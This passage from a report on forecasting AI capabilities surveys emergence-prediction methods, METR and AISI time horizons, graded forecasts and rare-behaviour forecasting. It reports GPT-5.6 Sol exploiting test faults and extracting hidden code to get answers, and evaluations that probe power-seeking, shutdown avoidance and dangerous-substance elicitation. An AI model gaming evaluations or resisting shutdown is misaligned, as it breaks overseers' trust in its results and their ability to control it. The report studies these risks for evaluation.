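Even the best of these is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous, as the researchers' one forecast of an unknown result shows. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a programming test. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted size by a factor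 of about three. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the turning point. It might speed up a change inside the model or draw out an ability the model already has. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Separating easy and hard questions

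Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, based on how much probability smaller models gave the correct option, and tracked performance on each group across 56 models. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. Among the smaller models, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

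One of the hard questions is where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave a probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Wu and Lo suggest that models' answers get worse for a while because the models first get better at a similar but easier task, such as answering the question as if the negation weren't there.

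Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, groups questions by difficulty into three sets. Using only models below the threshold, it fits one curve to the easiest set and another to the hardest, then extends both, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. They report that it captured the rise on three tests. However, they picked the threshold by hand from a graph that included the larger models, so the method had data right up to the point where scores took off. Scores on the easy questions turned upward at roughly the same point, so a forecaster whose models stopped well short of it would have seen those scores falling and had to guess that they would recover.

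### Giving hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier by giving models part of a worked solution. They varied the amount of help, H, from none (H = 0) to the whole solution (H = 1). Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without help, and more help had much the same effect as more computation. The researchers fitted both effects at once with an S-curve, which in simplified form is:

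accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, so it goes up by 1 with every tenfold increase. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. After fitting the curve to small models at every level of help, the forecaster sets H to zero and C to the value for the planned model. The following figures are invented, with β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6:

| Training computation | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
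|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 times | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 times | 18% | 82% | 99% |

In this example, giving a model half the solution raises its score as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. Someone who could test only the two smallest models would see scores near zero in the column without hints, but the six scores in the first two rows would be enough to work out the curve and predict 18 per cent for the largest model.

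As hints, the researchers showed the model the beginning of the solution, showed it the whole solution with random words hidden, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it wrote. In the forecast they highlight, they used the teacher with models from the open Delphi family trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 per cent. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the researchers added models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across five model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

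The teacher was an existing Meta model with the full solution in its prompt, so this forecast depended on a stronger model that could already produce correct answers with that help. The other two kinds of hint don't require a teacher, but the forecasts based on them were far off when predicting more than about ten times ahead. They erred in opposite directions, so averaging them helped. Weak models also can't make much use of a hint. Delphi models below 10²² operations got at most 12 per cent right even with the complete solution in the prompt.

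When the researchers used one training run at each level of computation instead of averaging several with different random seeds, the mean error of the teacher-based forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Their main results leave out families in which every model scored zero on the unaided test, because they considered such cases trivial to predict. Those results therefore don't show how often the method would forecast a rise that never comes.

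### Using models that already exist

Few developers release a full series of small models, but many publish test scores. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, use those published scores. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a forecaster can summarise them with a few underlying factors and relate those factors to computation across many developers' models. Wu and Lo object that such methods usually include models that have already passed the threshold, so forecasters are describing a jump that has happened instead of predicting one.

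In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They collected scores from about 7,000 models on six tests. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of computation should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83 per cent on an instruction-following test, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

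They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 per cent. This result is weaker than it seems, because a boundary set far too high would have every model below it and still miss by only 2 points. A second measure, which penalises errors in both directions, was also stable on those four tests. The average error in the share was 2.2 points when the boundary took computation into account, compared with 3.6 points when it was a single fixed score.

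The mathematics boundary kept moving. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, so a forecast based on early models would have been far too low. Even on the tests where the boundary was stable, Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of newer models but not larger ones, because they checked each boundary only within the range of computation that the earlier models covered.

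Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs, with results on 66 tasks from each. For a new model, the network takes the scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the other four fifths. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves relating loss to score, even though the S-curves used each model's true future loss.

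The network also did better than the S-curves on models with up to 12 billion parameters, though it had learnt only from models with up to 1 billion. In a test by Hu and colleagues, the network correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would finish with the better score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the S-curves. All the tasks were classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. A small average error can also hide a missed jump. If one of the 66 tasks jumped by 40 points halfway through the forecast period and the network predicted no change, the average error would rise by only about 0.3 points.

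A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to each step of someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore ran models over expert solutions and recorded, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. With these metrics, they used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from computation.

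The results were uneven. On one science test the proxy was 6.9 points off, while the forecast from computation was almost exact. No single proxy was best on every test, so the researchers had to choose one for each by checking how well it predicted later checkpoints from earlier ones. These forecasts cover one model and fairly easy tests. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues showed only that a combination of proxies could rank 18 existing models. Its average rank correlation with their true order was 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

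### Signals from inside a training run

Researchers can also look for a mechanism forming inside the model before it affects the scores. The best-known case is the induction head, the kind of attention head behind the copying that Baherwani and colleagues studied. If a text mentions Ada Byron and "Ada" later appears again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Byron" more probable as the next word. It relies on a simpler head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which marks each word with the one before it, so "Byron" is already marked as following "Ada". Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that the previous-token head forms first and that the ability to copy then appears abruptly.

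*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the strength of the previous-token head as an early warning that a model would learn to predict repeated text. Howe trained 30 two-layer models, which differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The warning came when the head's strength passed a fixed level. Howe counted the ability as present once the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive checks.

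The models gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the jump, about 15 per cent of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,525 for every model would have been off by at most 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were much more precise. Howe used half the runs to set the interval length, then gave each of the other 15 models an interval of about 300 steps, and all 15 gained the ability within it. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals were also right for 10 of 10 models of a different width and 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

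An alarm is useful only if it stays silent when the ability won't develop. Howe therefore tested it on models that could not develop induction heads, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had a single layer, and it stayed silent. Howe then tried to trigger a false alarm with a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The previous-token head formed because it helped prediction even without induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction could not develop.

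Requiring a slight improvement in copying to appear at the same time as the first sign removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the trap language. Across all the tests, the corrected alarm did not go off in any of the 33 runs where the ability could not form. By the 3/q rule, applied in reverse, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

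The fixed warning of 975 steps also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The gap between alarm and ability became 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84 per cent of the way to the ability, so a forecaster can estimate when the ability will appear by multiplying the alarm time by about 1.19. Howe set a range around this figure before testing it on 5 new runs, and all 5 fell within it.

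Howe is the only author, the models are tiny, and the study covers one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A developer training a very large model also has just one run, with no comparison runs in which the ability could not form. In public checkpoints of the larger Pythia and OLMo models, the previous-token head does form before the ability to copy, but the checkpoints aren't enough to tell how accurately an alarm would have predicted when the ability appeared in each run.

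### How often the standard fits fail

Each of these papers tests a method its own authors designed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites broader evidence on the standard method from a 2025 paper, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39 per cent of downstream tasks scale reliably. Patel and colleagues also conclude from that paper that most fits of test scores fail when forecasters extend them. The figure applies to conventional curves, not to hints or proxy metrics, but it suggests that a forecaster who fits an S-curve to an arbitrary test should expect the curve to fail more often than not.

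*Small-Scale Experiments* covers the earlier step, predicting loss from computation. Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of this unreliability to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

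Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. About 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one good combination about 28 per cent of the time for the small model and 73 per cent for the larger one. A developer who tries only a few settings will make the small models look worse than they are and misjudge how fast models improve with size.

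The researchers warn that extending the curve compounds small errors, even after thorough tuning. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows, rather than to calculate exact results. They also rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but this holds only when the models are trained on the same text. This may explain why loss was a poor guide in Patel and colleagues' ranking, where the 18 models came from six families trained on different data.

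### Gains from reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve models further through post-training. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Evidence on forecasting the gains from post-training is thin and mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training adds a lot on mathematics and following instructions but little on tests of knowledge, where models fresh from pretraining are already close to the boundary. The boundary also moved most in mathematics, so the amount of pretraining seems to be a poor guide to capability where post-training matters most.

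Patel and colleagues tracked proxy metrics for a version of OLMo-3-7B during post-training and extrapolated them to nearly twice the computation used for the fit. The average error was 3.8 per cent of the range the proxies covered. They didn't forecast test scores, though the proxies had a rank correlation of 0.84 with them. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the scores of finished, post-trained models, using the smaller models in a family to predict the larger ones. Their method can estimate what a developer would get by applying a similar recipe to a bigger model, but not what more reinforcement learning would add to the same model.

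Reinforcement learning teaches a model little from problems it never solves, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts rarely produces a correct solution to reinforce. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe several recent projects that get around this by starting the model partway through a correct solution during training. So a developer who measures a success rate near zero before such training can't assume that it will stay there.

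### Abilities with a name and a test

In every successful forecast, someone had already named the ability and built a test for it. Snell and colleagues needed training examples of the task, van Adrichem and colleagues needed worked solutions, Patel and colleagues needed expert-written text, and Howe needed a known mechanism. Hu and colleagues' network could make forecasts for tests it had never encountered, but only with the new model's early scores on those tests. Most of the forecasts were also for larger models that already existed, so the researchers knew that the ability would appear.

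Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that, as models improve, it will get harder to write test problems that have verified solutions and that the best models can't already solve. None of these methods applies to an ability that nobody has thought to test, as was the case with predicting reoffending until Ganguli and colleagues tried it.

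## How well forecasters have predicted frontier models

People who forecast frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, usually use measures that combine the results of many tests into one number. The two most common are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have grown steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate the trend.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and compares the agent's success with the time people needed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation fits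 a logistic curve, which falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model's chance of completing a task can be estimated as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50 per cent horizon), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 about a 27 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

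The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. An agent's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters multiply today's horizon by 2^(months ahead / doubling time). The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the 2025 paper. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending that by thirteen months gives 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 48 hours if it is four. The doubling time has not stayed constant. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

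METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It can locate the 50 per cent point on the curve only if the model fails often enough on long tasks. If a model with GPT-5's β attempted a set of twelve-hour tasks, a success rate of 70 per cent would imply a horizon of about 35 hours, 80 per cent about 68 hours, and 90 per cent about 190 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate on those longer tasks is about three tasks.

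Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

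Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these estimates might cut the 50 per cent horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, though the effect could be anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut. Horizons can also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

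METR has since tried to extend its scale. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

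### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI built its index to compare models that have taken different tests. The index assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if one took mostly easy benchmarks and the other mostly hard ones. The units are arbitrary, so forecasters work with points gained per year.

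Epoch puts the gain at 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that forecasters use to convert points into task lengths. Among the models METR has measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with about every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months and grow sevenfold in a year, while at 16.4 points it would double every 3.7 months and grow nearly tenfold.

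Those conversions are least reliable for long tasks, the ones forecasters most want to predict. METR has few dependable measurements of long horizons to check the five-point rule against, so a forecast about 40-hour tasks extrapolates from shorter ones. The index also depends on benchmarks that still separate the best models, and a test barely does so once several models score close to 100 per cent. A single score can also hide a large gain in one skill.

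Outsiders also don't see the newest models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's unreleased models as well as its public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a different reading, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

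Whether the faster rate will last depends on its cause. METR attributed most of it to AI doing more of the research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Readers can't tell from METR's report which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

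### The break in the cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures time horizons for hacking. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. To measure task length, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

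AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

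AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models then rose well above both trend lines. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. For a rough comparison, extending Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes by seven months gives about half an hour on the eight-month trend and about 45 minutes on the 4.7-month trend.

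AISI can't say how far the new models exceeded the trend, because its longest task takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit also makes them look weaker than they are. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps, and it thinks performance would probably still improve with more tokens.

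The ranges provide some separate evidence of a jump. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI first tested, so the estimate of what frontier models could do rose even though no new model had been released. However, the networks in these ranges were small and had no active defenders.

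It isn't clear whether the break was specific to hacking. METR's software tasks require related skills, and AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time on them only from 4.2 months to 4.0. That might mean hacking improved more abruptly than software work in general, or that METR's tasks were also too short to show the change. A trend line also can't show whether a developer trained a model to hack or whether the skill came with better programming. The break is evidence against extending AISI's curve, but it isn't a failed official forecast, because AISI had described the curve as an imperfect fit to past results and not a prediction.

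### Forecasts and outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. In a September 2025 paper, it found that both groups had underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a newer panel's forecasts, including scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. The median expert again forecast a low score for 2026. The panel disagreed widely about later years, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

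*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project checked the scenario's predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). According to the forum version, progress was 58 to 66 per cent of the forecast pace when the predictions are grouped by category, which is the method the project prefers. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. In a reply to a reader, the project also conceded that its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 had been too high. It had made that estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

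Individual researchers have also published forecasts specific enough to check. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, and described what that would have looked like on METR's scale. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50 per cent horizon for the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours. She revisited the forecast in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

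The table compares these forecasts with what happened. It includes AISI's two trends because readers could have used them as forecasts.

| Forecast or trend | Date it applies to | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs | Mid-2025 | About 75%, according to a commenter in tdo's thread | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: quantitative predictions together | 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project) | Too fast |
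| Greenblatt's fast scenario: 50% horizon of 8 hours | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 2026 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one problem set | Too slow |
| Cotra, median: 50% horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 within two months | Probably too slow |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times, as Mowshowitz reports | 2026 | Progress about 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | Too slow |
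| AISI: cyber horizon doubles every 8 months | From November 2025 | Revised to 4.7 months in February 2026 | Too slow |
| AISI: cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months | From February 2026 | Two new models well above the trend | Too slow |

Eight rows are too few to estimate an error rate, and they are not a random sample, since people are more likely to revisit forecasts that went clearly wrong. The forecast errors are also not independent, because one strong model, such as Mythos Preview, can make several forecasts too slow at once.

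The question Cotra forecast was sound but became hard to settle. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had given for the whole year. Her median was also above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements become unreliable. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

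An early check on an exponential forecast can also mislead. When GPT-5 came out, another commenter in the same thread took its 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against one of the curves in *AI 2027*, which the commenter read as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. No model had reached four hours by then, but Naam's version of METR's chart shows Mythos Preview doing so in early 2026, only months late.

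Critics still disagree about whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow, because they use different measures. Mowshowitz measures how much AI speeds up AI research, and considers METR's finding at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at the work AI companies actually give their agents. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that the task length in the original scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100, and that estimates derived from the Epoch index were too high by a factor of 33 to 41.

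Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone familiar with it might finish up to ten times faster. The rest may reflect messier work, or staff handing over harder jobs as agents improve. The required success rate also matters. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. An agent can therefore become much more useful for work that someone will check while remaining too unreliable to work unsupervised.

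### Three kinds of error

In most of the errors in the table, forecasters misjudged how fast an existing measure would rise. These errors are the easiest to correct because each new model adds a data point. AISI, for example, revised its estimate of the doubling time within three months.

A forecaster can also predict the trend correctly but give the wrong date for a threshold, such as the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research. The date depends on where the threshold lies as well as on the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project's revision of its forecast shows how an error in speed affects the predicted date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the main acceleration would happen during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected slower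 growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later still, before allowing for AI's own contribution to research.

By November 2026 the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had returned to predicting the "intelligence explosion" for 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a system that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent, and objected to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Median forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus had previously shifted to later dates. These changes show that a year or less of new data can shift the forecasts, but not that any forecast was wrong, since the events have not happened and their final dates have not passed.

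Long-range forecasts contain few predicted dates for new abilities that can be graded yet. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* checks eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The scorecard rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, was about the structure of the industry rather than when an ability would arrive.

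The remaining error is that forecasters fail to name a capability at all, and none of the table's eight rows contains an example. Surveys, like the methods that extrapolate from weaker models, cover only abilities that someone has thought to test. The choice of questions also reflects what forecasters are worried about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that helped to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research produces a surge in capabilities. Failing to predict an important ability outside that worldview would not have lowered any forecaster's score.

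Once someone notices an ability that forecasters omitted and builds a test for it, later forecasts are about how fast it will improve, and the record no longer shows the omission. AISI had been testing for hacking well before Mythos Preview, so the cyber break was not such an omission. To measure omissions, researchers would have to collect open-ended lists of expected abilities in advance, then have independent judges decide which important new ones were missing. The judges would need to agree on how broad an ability is, because "hacking" would cover almost anything Mythos Preview did, while "completing the Cooling Tower range" is so specific that no one outside AISI would have thought to list it.

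## Predicting what a model will do once it is in use

A capability test measures whether a model can do something when a tester tries to get it to. It doesn't show how often the model will do it in ordinary use, especially if the developer has trained it not to. For example, a model may be able to lie about its own work but do so in only one reply out of 100,000.

Testers will probably miss a behaviour that has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each reply. The chance of at least one case in 1,000 test replies is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1 per cent. After release, 100 million replies would contain about 1,000 cases. A developer would need about 300,000 test replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case (the 3/q rule, where q is the chance per reply), and a person or an automated system would have to check them all.

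A model that produces a behaviour on average once in 100,000 prompts might have the same small chance of producing it on every prompt, or it might produce it every time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. In the second case, anyone who finds that prompt can get the behaviour whenever they like. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the risk varies between prompts as well as its average.

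### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this variation. They call the chance that a particular prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts users will send.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, by having the model answer it many times or by calculating the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
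3. Keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, which is 1 in 100,000 if users will send 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability moves towards zero by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in prompts. In this invented example it shrinks by a quarter each time:

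| Number of prompts | Base-10 logarithm of the highest p | Highest p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly not see the behaviour being tested for. But according to the forecast, if users send 100,000 prompts, at least one of those prompts will probably be one that produces the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time.

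The researchers tested the method on requests for how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000.

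The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they would rarely have mattered in practice. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release.

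Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no test prompt had yet made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

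The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, only more of them. But attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a more capable model. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so a single unusual one can skew it. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, while companies' models answer billions of queries a day.

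### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make its test prompts resemble real use by taking them from past conversations. Its researchers described this approach in December 2025. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well a more developed version of the method predicts misbehaviour.

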